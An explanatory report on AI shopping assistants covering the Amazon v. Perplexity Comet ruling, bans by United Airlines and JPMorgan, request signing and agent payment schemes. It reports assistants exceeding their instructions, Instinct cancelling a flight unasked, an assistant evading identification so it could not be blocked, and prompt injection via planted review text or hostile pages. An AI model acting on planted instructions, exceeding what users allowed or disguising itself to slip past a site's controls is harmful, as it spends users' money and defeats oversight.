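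Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about how Comet should identify itself in its user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends with each request. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. Comet is built on the same open-source code as Chrome, and other browsers built on that code also send Chrome's label, so the label alone doesn't prove an intent to deceive. But Perplexity had an obvious reason to avoid being recognised, and it kept the label after Amazon had asked for a change.

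Amazon sent its letter on 31 October and sued four days later. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes the complaint, in which Amazon argued that a trespass is just as unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick".

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Amazon had to show that it was likely to win the case. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says Chesney reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, and that it didn't matter whether customers had. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that she considered it a close question.

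The order was due to take effect on 17 March. That day, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had put the order on hold. Comet could therefore stay on Amazon during the appeal.

### Which computers contact Amazon

The outcome of the appeal depended on how Comet works. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026) describes three parts: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in the appeal together with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and three other organisations. After the ruling, EFF pointed out that the judges had found this description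 of the system the clearest.

When a user asks Comet to buy something on Amazon, the following happens:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. If the user has logged in, the browser sends Amazon's cookie with the request.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with what the user asked for.
3. The servers work out the next step, such as adding an item to the basket, and send instructions back to the assistant.
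4. The assistant carries out the step in the browser, which sends the resulting request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers choose what to click, but according to this description, they never exchange data with Amazon's servers, and every request Amazon receives comes from the user's own computer.

### The two arguments

Amazon's case under the CFAA had four steps:

1. The owner of a site decides who may enter the parts of it that require a login. A customer can't give that permission to another company.
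2. Amazon told Perplexity to stay out and tried to block Comet.
3. Perplexity's servers direct the assistant, so whatever the assistant does in an account is Perplexity's act.
4. Perplexity therefore entered customers' accounts without authorisation, which the CFAA prohibits.

The missing label supports the second step. It made Amazon's refusal hard to enforce, and Amazon could present it as evidence that Perplexity knew it wasn't welcome. But if the other steps are correct, an assistant that identified itself and continued after a refusal would also break the law.

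Amazon publicly compared Comet to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it said operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Buy with Pro better than Comet. A delivery company deals directly with the restaurant, as Perplexity did with Amazon when it ordered through its own accounts, but Comet's users shop through accounts that Amazon gave them.

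Perplexity's answer, which ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) sets out alongside Amazon's, also had four steps:

1. To "access" a computer under the CFAA means to enter it.
2. Only the user's browser enters Amazon's computers. Perplexity receives its screenshots separately, from the user.
3. The assistant acts at the user's direction, much as a browser does when it fills in a stored address.
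4. The user is therefore the one who accesses the account, and Perplexity doesn't access it at all.

If this is right, Amazon's refusal has no effect under the CFAA, because Perplexity never accessed the site. The companies disagreed mainly about Amazon's third step, that directing the assistant amounts to accessing the site.

The comparison with a stored address is weak because a browser fills in an address the user has already chosen, while Comet's servers may decide which of forty kettles to buy. But Perplexity doesn't need the comparison if all that matters is whose computer sends the request.

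### The ruling of 4 August

At the hearing in June, one judge worried about "unintended consequences" if the court upheld the injunction, according to Riley (2026), in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*. On 4 August the three judges cancelled the injunction. They concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers.

The judges began with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. They took "whoever" to mean a person, so the assistant couldn't be the one accessing Amazon's computers. They wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They then considered whether Perplexity itself had used this tool to access Amazon's computers, and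 decided that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions was not enough.

The rule of lenity supported the same result. Under this rule, courts read ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused, and the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for private lawsuits. The judges feared that if Perplexity's access were a crime, customers who used Comet could be guilty of helping. They doubted that Congress had meant to expose shoppers to criminal liability.

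This test is fairly easy to apply, but it doesn't account for the security risk. If text planted in a product review tricked Comet into buying the wrong item, the decision to buy it would have come from Perplexity's servers, not the user. Under the test, the user would still be the person who accessed Amazon.

Amazon had also sued under a California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The judges rejected that claim for the same reason, but their reasoning is easier to question here. The law defines access to include instructing a computer or causing input to it, according to a passage quoted by McSherry and colleagues. Perplexity's servers send instructions that lead, two steps later, to input to Amazon's computers. The judges accepted that this definition was broader but held that it also depends on who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this was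 the user.

### How the courts used earlier cases

Amazon relied most on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power gathered people's updates from several social networks on one page and, with their consent, used their Facebook accounts to send promotional messages. Facebook sent Power a letter demanding that it stop, and also put up blocks against it. As Jones Day (2026) explains, the court held that Facebook could withdraw Power's access even though users had willingly shared their logins. The court also held that Power broke the CFAA by continuing after the letter.

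The Comet case closely resembles *Power Ventures*. Both companies had their users' consent, and both continued after a letter and a technical block. Chesney found for Amazon on much the same basis, and anyone who thinks the site's permission is what matters would find the two cases hard to distinguish.

The appeals judges distinguished the 2016 Facebook v. Power Ventures decision by first asking whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's servers at all. In 2016 the court had mainly discussed whether Power had authorisation, and Ropes & Gray note that it simply assumed Power had accessed Facebook's servers. Power's own systems caused messages to appear on Facebook without going through a user's computer first, and Perplexity's systems didn't do the equivalent on Amazon.

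*Meta v. BrandTotal* concerned a browser extension, which was closer to Comet in this respect. A trial judge had found that the extension didn't access Meta's servers when it collected data that Meta had already sent to users' computers. But Comet also clicks and buys, so the appeals judges didn't treat that case as settling the matter either. They took their definition of access, entering a computer system or part of one, from the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*.

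McSherry and colleagues had offered the judges another argument for ruling for Perplexity, though the judges didn't need it. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting information from public web pages isn't access "without authorization", because nothing restricts access to them. Anyone can view most of Amazon's product pages without logging in. The argument would therefore protect an assistant that compares prices, but it is much weaker for one that pays with a stored card, because that requires logging in.

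*Power Ventures* is still good law. If a company uses its own servers to enter customers' accounts after the site's operator has told it to stop, the customers' consent will probably not be a defense.

### Amazon's security claims

Amazon also argued that Comet put its customers at risk. Kaba pointed out that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories but disclaimed responsibility for keeping data secure. He cited published reports of prompt injection and phishing, including Guardio's tests with fake pages. He also argued that an assistant that hides its identity interferes with Amazon's efforts to manage such risks.

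According to McSherry and colleagues, the user's Amazon password stays on the user's computer and never reaches Perplexity. Perplexity's browser, Comet, also stores Amazon's cookie on that computer, as Chrome and Firefox do. No part of Comet obtains full card numbers or past orders unless the user, or the assistant on the user's instructions, opens a page that displays them.

Both descriptions can be true, because a company's terms may permit more than its software does. EFF's answer is good on stolen passwords but weaker on misuse of a logged-in session. If a hostile page fools the assistant, it doesn't need the password, because the browser is already logged in. If the assistant then opens the order history, a screenshot of that page may go to Perplexity's servers, whether or not the user wanted the page open.

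Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the appeals judges. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that they found the evidence of cyber risk limited. Amazon also complained that Comet might miss the best price or the chance to add an item to a scheduled delivery. The judges considered this harm abstract and thought customers would blame the assistant they had chosen. They were assessing the evidence Amazon had submitted early in the case, so their finding doesn't establish that Comet is safe.

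EFF was more worried about what other sites could do with Amazon's theory. If ignoring a site's wishes were enough to break a hacking law, a site could threaten the makers of password managers, screen readers for blind people, or price comparison tools. McSherry and colleagues list earlier cases in which companies, including Southwest Airlines and Ryanair, used the CFAA against price comparison. This risk is a good reason to keep criminal law out of such disputes, but a weaker reason to let a shopping assistant refuse to identify itself, because sites could require identification without criminal penalties.

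### What the ruling left open

The judges decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", they wrote. They didn't rule on whether Perplexity had authorisation, or on whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that a private claim under the CFAA requires.

The most obvious remaining option is a contract claim. The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, which already require AI assistants to identify themselves. United Airlines has taken a similar approach with its contract terms. A company that loses under the CFAA can still win on contract. Ropes & Gray point out that hiQ won its CFAA appeal but was later found to have breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

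But Amazon's customers are the ones who accept its terms when they shop. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, asks how the ruling affects them. If the customer is the one who accesses the site, Amazon might sue the customer, though a retailer has good commercial reasons not to, and closing the account would be easier. Goldman worries that if sites can put up contractual barriers everywhere, people could break rules they have never read. But he also asks why the law shouldn't respect a refusal as clear as Amazon's.

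Amazon could also sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for instance by arguing that Comet interferes with its servers. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated RMG, whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. As he reads it, the brokers ran the software themselves, with continuing help from RMG. Because that arrangement looks a lot like Comet's and Ticketmaster won on several legal theories, Perplexity could still lose on other grounds.

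The ruling gives much less protection to assistants that run on a company's own computers. With a remote browser like Instinct's, the company's machine contacts the site directly, which makes the case harder to distinguish from *Power Ventures*. The result might also change if the developer had more control, even if the browser is on the user's laptop.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their assistants visit. That is sensible legal advice, but following it by running the assistant in a browser on the user's laptop may weaken security. That browser may already be logged in to the user's email, bank and shops, which could expose more accounts to a planted instruction than a remote browser that starts with none of those logins.

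### Amazon tries again

On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. Amazon argued that the ruling had weakened site owners' ability to set terms for powerful and potentially destructive AI assistants, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court denied the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

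By 21 September Amazon had returned to the trial court with an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's accusation that Perplexity gave the Ninth Circuit an account that did not match what its own servers did. If Amazon can prove that those servers contacted its store directly, that would disprove the fact the August ruling rests on. Amazon has just lost an appeal, and its accusation is so far unproven.

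Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's assistant. The judges had refused to bar Perplexity from Amazon's store, but they had not ordered Amazon to admit any assistant, so it was still free to block them. A site can still use technical blocks if it can recognise the assistant.

### Why sites can't tell assistants from fraudsters

Websites have difficulty recognising an assistant, even one that identifies itself, because the user-agent string is plain text that the sender chooses. If Amazon admitted every browser labelled "Comet assistant", criminals could give their own software the same label within minutes.

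Network addresses are somewhat better evidence. A company that runs remote browsers can publish the addresses they use, and a site can check each visitor against the list. But the list needs constant upkeep, and other customers of the same cloud provider may later receive those addresses. This check doesn't work for a browser on the user's laptop, which connects through the user's home network.

The site can then judge only by behaviour. A thief with a stolen password often logs in from an unfamiliar browser, goes straight to an expensive item and has it sent to a new address. An assistant buying a birthday present for the user's sister may do the same. If the site blocks all such purchases, it turns away paying customers, but it can't relax the rule without letting in thieves. American Express and eBay were both suspicious of assistants that a customer or researcher had set up, which was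 reasonable given what the companies could see.

### Signing each request

An assistant's operator can instead sign its requests in a way that nobody else can copy. The method comes from HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard published in 2024. Web Bot Auth, a set of drafts at the IETF, adapts it for bots and AI assistants. It works as follows:

1. The operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
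2. Before the assistant sends a request, its software lists the parts of the request to be covered and signs them with the private key.
3. The assistant sends the request with the signature and a pointer to the operator's website.
4. The site fetches the public key, or uses a copy it has kept, and checks the signature against the request it received.
5. If the signature is valid, the site knows which operator it is dealing with and can apply its own rules. It might let the assistant search but not buy, for example.

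In symbols, the operator computes *s* = Sign(*K*, *m*), where *K* is the private key and *m* is the text made from the covered parts. The site then checks whether Verify(*P*, *m*, *s*) succeeds, where *P* is the public key. In Kim and Kim's system, the assistant and the website shared one secret key, so either could have produced the code. Here the site has only the public key, so it can check signatures but can't make them. The operator can therefore publish one key for every site, and a thief who breaks into one site can't use that key to pose as the assistant at another.

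The signed text includes details that stop someone from copying a signature and using it again:

| Signed detail | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The site's domain | Using a signature made for one site on another |
| Creation and expiry times | Using an old signature |
| A random number (optional) | Using the same signature twice before it expires |
| A label for the purpose | Passing off a signature made for something else |

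Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, applies the same method to shopping. Visa vets the operators, and a shop can check their signatures against keys that Visa publishes. A shop that has never heard of a small assistant company can therefore rely on Visa's vetting. The signature also shows whether the assistant is browsing or ready to pay.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's private key signed the parts of the request it covers. If Instinct had signed its requests, Resy and eBay could have recognised its software and restricted the software instead of the customers' accounts.

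The signature doesn't identify the user. One operator may sign for a million customers with the same key, so the site still relies on the login to identify the account. The signature also doesn't show what the user allowed. Instinct could have put a valid signature on its request to cancel the flight. Proving what the user authorized requires a separate credential, which payment companies are trying to provide.

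The Web Bot Auth drafts require the signature to cover where the request is going, but not booking details such as the dates or price. The underlying standard lets an operator sign those details too. Signing them would help settle a dispute over whether the assistant or the hotel got the dates wrong, but it wouldn't show whether the user wanted those dates.

A signature also doesn't show that an assistant is behaving well. An assistant that has followed a planted instruction will sign the harmful request like any other. A criminal can use a respectable assistant to spend on stolen cards, or can set up a new domain and publish a key there, so that the signature is genuine but identifies a company nobody has reason to trust. Sites therefore need some record of which operators behave well, and whoever keeps that record gains power over which assistants can shop. EFF's concern about competition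 applies here too, since a large shop could use signatures to admit its business partners and refuse a rival's assistant.

Signing is also voluntary, so a request without a signature might come from a person or from an assistant whose developer prefers not to identify it. Developers that expect to be blocked, as Perplexity did, will have more reason to sign if sites offer something in return, such as fewer CAPTCHAs or a higher limit on requests.

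Perplexity also couldn't safely put its private key in every copy of Comet, because someone would soon extract it and use it to sign their own requests. Perplexity could instead keep the key on its servers and sign each request there before the browser sends it. Amazon would still receive the request from the user's computer, but Perplexity would have helped make it, which might weaken the argument that won the appeal.

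## United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase refuse AI assistants

A company that can't tell a customer's assistant from a fraudster's software can refuse both. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines barred passengers from using AI assistants to book flights, change them or buy extras. Two days later, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank by assets, was blocking assistants that shop with cards customers have given them. United's ban is mainly a contract term, so United has to find out that someone has broken it before it can enforce it. JPMorgan can decline a payment immediately, but it also has to recognise that an assistant is making the payment.

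### What United's contract bars

The ban is in United's contract of carriage, the terms that passengers accept by buying a ticket or simply by flying. Rijo (2026), in *United bans AI agents from buying its tickets, seats and upgrades*, goes through the revised rules:

| Rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Defines an AI agent |
| 5.H | Lists bookings United will cancel without notice, now including any that an AI agent made, changed or serviced |
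| 6.J.6 | Prohibits using an AI agent to make, change or service a ticket, or to buy any product or service |
| 6.K | Sets out the penalties for breaking the rules |

The definition covers any software or service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a passenger, including a browser with AI features. It applies even if a person watches and approves everything the software does. A customer who checks and approves the flight, date and total on their phone would still break the rule if the assistant then submits the form. A customer who uses an assistant to find the flight but completes the purchase personally should be within the rule.

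The ban also covers check-in and account changes, according to Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026). It includes assistants in search engines and messaging apps and AI tools offered by travel agencies, so customers can't avoid it by booking elsewhere. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* mentions Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots as assistants people already use for shopping errands.

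Dundas explains in *United to AI Booking Bots* that an assistant can still search for a United flight. The definition mentions searching, but Rule 6.J.6 prohibits only the later steps. The wording is not entirely clear, though, and Schlappig (2026) warns in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* that it might affect tools that look for seats bookable with miles.

Southern (2026), in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*, reports that United's terms let search engines index its public pages but require AI agents to have written permission. The terms also bar "grounding", or using the airline's data to support an AI system's answers. An assistant that reads fares from United's website could therefore break these terms even if it leaves the purchase to the customer.

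United can also make exceptions by giving written permission. Its announcement refers to "unauthorized" third-party assistants, so a developer that reaches an agreement with United could presumably still sell United tickets.

### The same penalties as for fare tricks

United added AI agents to a list of prohibited practices that already included hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller buys a longer trip because it is cheaper and gets off at the connection. Under Rule 6.K, the airline can cancel the rest of a passenger's trip, refuse them boarding or ban them permanently. It can also delete their miles, close their MileagePlus loyalty account and charge them the full value of the ticket after they have flown.

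Rijo points out that the examples in Rule 6.K are all older ticketing tricks, but its general wording covers any breach of the rules. United may never use the harsher penalties against a customer whose assistant booked an ordinary flight. They would be hard to justify because that customer paid the advertised fare, whereas a hidden-city traveller pays less than United intended.

Cancellation is the more likely penalty. United doesn't promise any notice, so a traveller might discover on the day of departure that they have no seat. A replacement bought that day could cost far more than the original ticket.

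### United's security reasons

United (2026) announced the ban without naming any incident that led to it. The airline warned that sharing a login with an assistant can expose sensitive information, and that the assistant might buy something, change an account or spend miles when the customer didn't want it to. It also argued that automated actions could break federal aviation rules.

The warning about logins applies more to Instinct, which can use stored passwords, than to Comet, which according to EFF leaves them on the user's own machine. Airlines also commonly let people buy a ticket without logging in, so an assistant may need only the passenger's details and a card. An AI tool at a travel agency may not need a United login either, but the ban applies to all these cases.

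Unwanted purchases and changes are a real risk, as when Instinct cancelled a passenger's flight. Customers could protect themselves by approving each purchase, but United's definition makes no exception for purchases they approve. United has some reason for this, since it can't see what the customer approved or how carefully.

United could get better evidence of a customer's approval by asking the customer directly. Many customers already have its app on their phones, and the airline could use it to show them the flight, date and total before issuing a ticket. The assistant would then have no control over how the purchase is described, much as in Kodathala and colleagues' system. Customers would approve with one tap and would catch many wrong dates.

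A mistaken flight booking is also easier to undo than many other purchases. If the flight is at least a week away, a US rule requires airlines either to hold the fare for 24 hours or to let the customer cancel within that time without penalty. A customer who reads the confirmation email promptly can often get their money back. The rule helps less if the assistant cancels a flight by mistake, because the seat may be gone or the fare may have risen.

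Miles need more protection than credit cards in one respect, because a customer whose assistant spends 60,000 miles on the wrong flight mostly has to rely on United to return them. If the assistant misuses a credit card, the customer can complain to the card issuer as well as the airline. United could prevent assistants from spending miles and still let them buy tickets with money.

### The dangerous-goods statement

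As an example of a federal rule, United says a human must acknowledge at check-in that their bags contain no banned substances, such as explosives. The announcement doesn't cite the rule, but it is probably section 175.25 of the US hazardous materials regulations. That section requires airlines to tell passengers which dangerous goods they can't bring, both when they buy a ticket and when they check in. Passengers who complete either step without involving another person must acknowledge that they have seen the information.

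An assistant's role under this rule is unclear. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated an assistant as a tool, not a person. That case was about a different law, but if regulators took the same view, a passenger using an assistant would count as checking in alone and would have to make the acknowledgement personally, as United says.

Showing passengers the warning also has a practical benefit, because many don't know that they mustn't put a power bank in a checked suitcase, where a battery fire is harder to reach. An assistant can tick the box without knowing what is in the suitcase, and the passenger who packed it may never see the question. Passengers who tick the box themselves have a chance to notice the warning, though many tick such boxes without reading them.

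This is the best of United's reasons, but it justifies only a small part of the ban. The airline could let an assistant choose the flight and the seat, then send the dangerous-goods question to the passenger's phone. It could do the same at check-in and withhold the boarding pass until the passenger answers. Neither step requires banning assistants from changing seats or buying upgrades.

### Another middleman

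Some critics suspect that United is protecting its sales. Gary Leff, whose blog View from the Wing was the first to report the ban, according to Rijo, attributed it to chief executive Scott Kirby not wanting another middleman. Schlappig was surprised by the ban because he considers United easily the most tech-savvy airline in the country.

The commercial worry is reasonable. Aviation Week describes a risk that airlines will lose influence over pricing, extras and loyalty if AI assistants control shopping and booking. United's own website can offer customers more legroom or a checked bag before they pay. An assistant told to find the cheapest suitable flight will probably ignore those offers, and may choose another airline to save $15.

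The scope of the ban fits this explanation better than the security one. The ban covers even supervised assistants and travel agencies' tools, and United lists it among its measures against fare tricks. United could have limited a security rule to assistants that hold a customer's login, or to actions the customer hasn't approved. The security concerns may still be genuine, since an airline can worry about both stolen miles and lost sales, and one broad rule is easier to write than several narrow ones.

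### JPMorgan blocks accounts, then cards

JPMorgan began by restricting outside AI agents' access to customers' bank accounts. On 13 October, chief executive Jamie Dimon said while discussing the bank's quarterly results that it would not give every outside agent access, according to *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026). The bank has blocked some services that use customers' shared credentials and that let assistants move money.

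There is weak evidence of a problem behind this decision. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* cites an Axios report that some assistants had accessed customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

Other large banks have taken similar steps. Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* lists Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Citi alongside JPMorgan. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) also attributes the restrictions to security concerns. Banks have a stronger case than United for refusing shared logins, because one password may give access to all of a customer's savings, and a transfer can be very hard to recover. Many banks also offer budgeting apps a safer alternative to shared logins through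 Plaid, which arranges read-only connections.

The block reported in November concerns credit cards. A card number is a bearer credential, meaning that whoever holds it can use it. A customer who types one into a chat with an assistant can't later revoke only the assistant's access, because replacing the card also cuts off every shop and subscription that uses it.

These payments are hard to recognise because an ordinary charge doesn't show who entered the card number. Some shops use 3-D Secure, a check that sends the card issuer details of the buyer's browser and network address and can require a code. A data-centre address may indicate a remote browser like Instinct's, but the check would probably miss an assistant running on the customer's own laptop.

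JPMorgan does not seem to object to assistants paying with its cards if it has agreed to the arrangement. In December, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the bank was in talks with leading technology companies about building its cards into their assistants. Such an arrangement could let the bank know which assistant was paying and set conditions, perhaps through card tokens.

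American Express had already taken a similar approach. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company would protect customers from mistaken purchases by assistants registered with it, and that its software kit for developers gives payment credentials only to verified assistants.

If copied card numbers are blocked, customers can still let the assistant fill the basket and then complete the payment themselves. Many may prefer this. According to PYMNTS, 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an assistant reaches the checkout on a $300 purchase.

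### What a ban can and can't do

Airlines and banks had good reason to distrust automation before AI assistants existed. Criminals use software to try stolen card numbers on payment pages and find out which still work. A company that sees rapid, automated payments can't safely assume they come from customers' assistants.

A contract term won't stop those criminals, who are already breaking the law, but it is more likely to influence honest developers. A large technology company that hopes to work with United will probably make its assistant stop before the purchase, while a less careful developer may carry on and try to avoid detection. The ban could therefore remove some of the safer assistants first.

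Rule 6.J.6 also gives customers a reason to hide an assistant's mistakes. Suppose a customer asks Comet for a flight on 20 August and it books 20 September. United sees an ordinary booking from the customer's home. Customers who blame the assistant admit to breaking the rule, so it is safer to say that they picked the wrong month. United then never learns that the assistant failed and can't warn other customers.

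United has promised guidance in its online Digital Trust Center on how to protect accounts and get help when an assistant does something the customer didn't intend. That is useful, but customers would be more likely to ask for help if United also promised not to penalise them for reporting a mistake.

The ban also creates a risk for people who don't use assistants. Someone who fills in forms quickly, or connects through an employer's network, might look automated. If United cancelled their booking, they would have to show that they had typed everything themselves, and few people keep evidence of that.

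United's rule against AI assistants lets it act without first proving fraud or damage. If an assistant reserves dozens of seats while looking for a better fare, the airline can cancel all the reservations for breaking its rules. A clear rule may also discourage some customers from giving a password to an assistant they know little about. The Ninth Circuit left companies free to enforce their terms.

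JPMorgan's block puts less of the risk on the customer than United's does. When the bank declines a card, the customer or the assistant usually finds out immediately, and the customer can pay in person. A United customer may not learn that a flight booking was cancelled until weeks after the purchase. United could reduce that harm by checking for assistants before it issues a ticket and asking the customer to complete the booking, instead of cancelling it later.

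United has encouraged other companies to consider similar measures, and noted that banks and retailers had already acted. Booking.com, another travel company, had done so a year earlier. Some smaller US banks, however, are moving toward allowing assistants. United has said it will keep evaluating how assistants work with its services, so it may eventually allow some of them.

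## Payment credentials made for AI assistants

A customer who gives an AI assistant a card number lets it pay any merchant that accepts the card, for any amount up to the credit limit, until the card expires or the bank cancels it. The user in the Phoenix example wanted one hotel room, but the assistant could also use the same number to buy concert tickets next month.

A card token stands in for a card number and may work only at one merchant, on one phone or for one assistant. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, records which card each token stands for. When a merchant submits a token, the network checks these restrictions, finds the card and asks the issuer to approve the charge. A thief who copies a token made for one assistant will have trouble using it elsewhere, and a user who stops trusting the assistant can cancel the token and keep the card. Apple Pay has worked this way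 for years, so banks and shops already know how to handle tokens.

### Agent Pay, Visa's scheme and ChatGPT Wallet

Mastercard announced Agent Pay, its token scheme for AI assistants, in April 2025. In outline, it would handle the Phoenix booking like this:

1. Before any purchase, Mastercard vets and registers the assistant.
2. The user adds a card, and the issuer confirms that the card is theirs. Mastercard creates a token for that card and that assistant.
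3. The assistant chooses a room, and the user approves the payment, for instance with a fingerprint.
4. The assistant gives the hotel the token and a one-time code.
5. The hotel's payment company passes both to Mastercard, which checks them, looks up the real card and tells the issuer that an assistant is paying.
6. The issuer approves or declines the charge.

Mastercard tells the issuer when an assistant is paying, so a bank such as JPMorgan could accept registered assistants and keep blocking the rest. But according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely share what the customer authorised an assistant to do.

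Visa announced a similar scheme the same month, with more emphasis on limits that the customer sets. Jack Forestell, Visa's product chief, expected assistants to check with the buyer about a specific plane ticket at first. Later, a customer might let an assistant spend up to $1,500 on any airline that flew the route (O'Brien, 2025, *Visa wants to give AI your credit card to buy groceries*). Customers could also agree to share their card history with the assistant, which might improve its recommendations but would give another company a detailed record of what they buy.

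OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, the same day that PYMNTS reported JPMorgan's block on cards. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that it accepts Visa, Mastercard and American Express cards issued in the US. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. Wallet records the approval, and the card network supplies a token only after this.

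That token consists of a card number, a security code and an expiry date, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). An assistant can therefore type it into an ordinary payment form, and neither the assistant nor the shop sees the real card details. This makes Wallet more useful than most of its rivals on websites made for people.

Wallet is too new to judge. OpenAI has so far offered it only to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. The company eventually wants to give assistants more control over purchases, but its earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, struggled. When Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in June, neither company knew exactly what it would look like for users, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

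OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a more restrictive arrangement for merchants willing to build an integration. OpenAI sends a request to a payment company, which returns a credential that works only within the limits of the purchase the user approved. Each request has its own key, so a request repeated after a dropped connection shouldn't count as a new one.

### Google's protocol and its mandates

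A payment token limited to one hotel and $900 would still let an assistant book the wrong week. To prevent that, someone has to compare the order with what the user wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with mandates, which are signed records of what the user has allowed.

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. The launch version had separate mandates for the user's intent, the basket and the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the assistant may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open, with limits for a future purchase, or closed, applying to one finished order.

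| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable merchants and items | The user | The merchant |
| Open payment | Acceptable payees, amounts and cards | The user | The credential provider and card network |
| Closed checkout | One finished order | The user, or the assistant if the user is away | The merchant |
| Closed payment | One payment for that order | The user, or the assistant if the user is away | The credential provider, card network and payment processor |

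The credential provider, often a digital wallet, supplies the card token. The payment processor takes payments for the merchant. A mandate also needs a trusted surface, AP2's term for a screen that shows the user the mandate and collects their approval. Ordinary software, not a language model, has to run this screen.

In AP2, the "user's signature" can come from a key that the user holds or from the assistant's developer, who signs on the user's behalf after the user approves on the developer's own screen. The second option is easier to set up, but every merchant then has to trust the developer to ask the user properly and to keep the signing key away from the assistant.

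AP2's designers assumed that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treated the assistant as a possible attacker and required ordinary software to do all the checking.

### How a mandate is tied to the order

The merchant starts by signing the order, which lists the items, the total and any terms. Call the signed order *C*. Anyone who has it can compute

*h* = H(*C*)

where H is a hash function and *h* is the order's fingerprint. The closed checkout mandate and the closed payment mandate both contain *h*. If the hotel changes the dates or raises the price, the fingerprint changes and neither mandate fits the new order.

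Under UCP, a shopping standard that works with AP2, the checkout mandate must also include the merchant's full signed order. The signature on the mandate then covers the hotel's signature, so the hotel can't later deny having offered the room at that price. The credential provider sees the payee, the total and the fingerprint, but doesn't need to see what the customer bought.

Open mandates need extra protection because they exist before there is an order. Each one contains the assistant's public key, so only that assistant can turn it into a closed mandate. A thief who copied the open mandates but not the assistant's private key couldn't use them. The closed mandate contains a fingerprint of the open one, and the open payment mandate can include a fingerprint of the open checkout mandate.

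### Buying with the user present

If the user is available to approve the finished order, the purchase runs as follows:

1. The assistant assembles an order, and the merchant signs it.
2. The trusted screen displays the order and the payment details. The user approves, and the screen's software has both closed mandates signed.
3. The assistant sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a token for this purchase.
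4. The assistant sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current order.
5. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order, then charges the card.
6. The merchant signs a checkout receipt and the processor signs a payment receipt.

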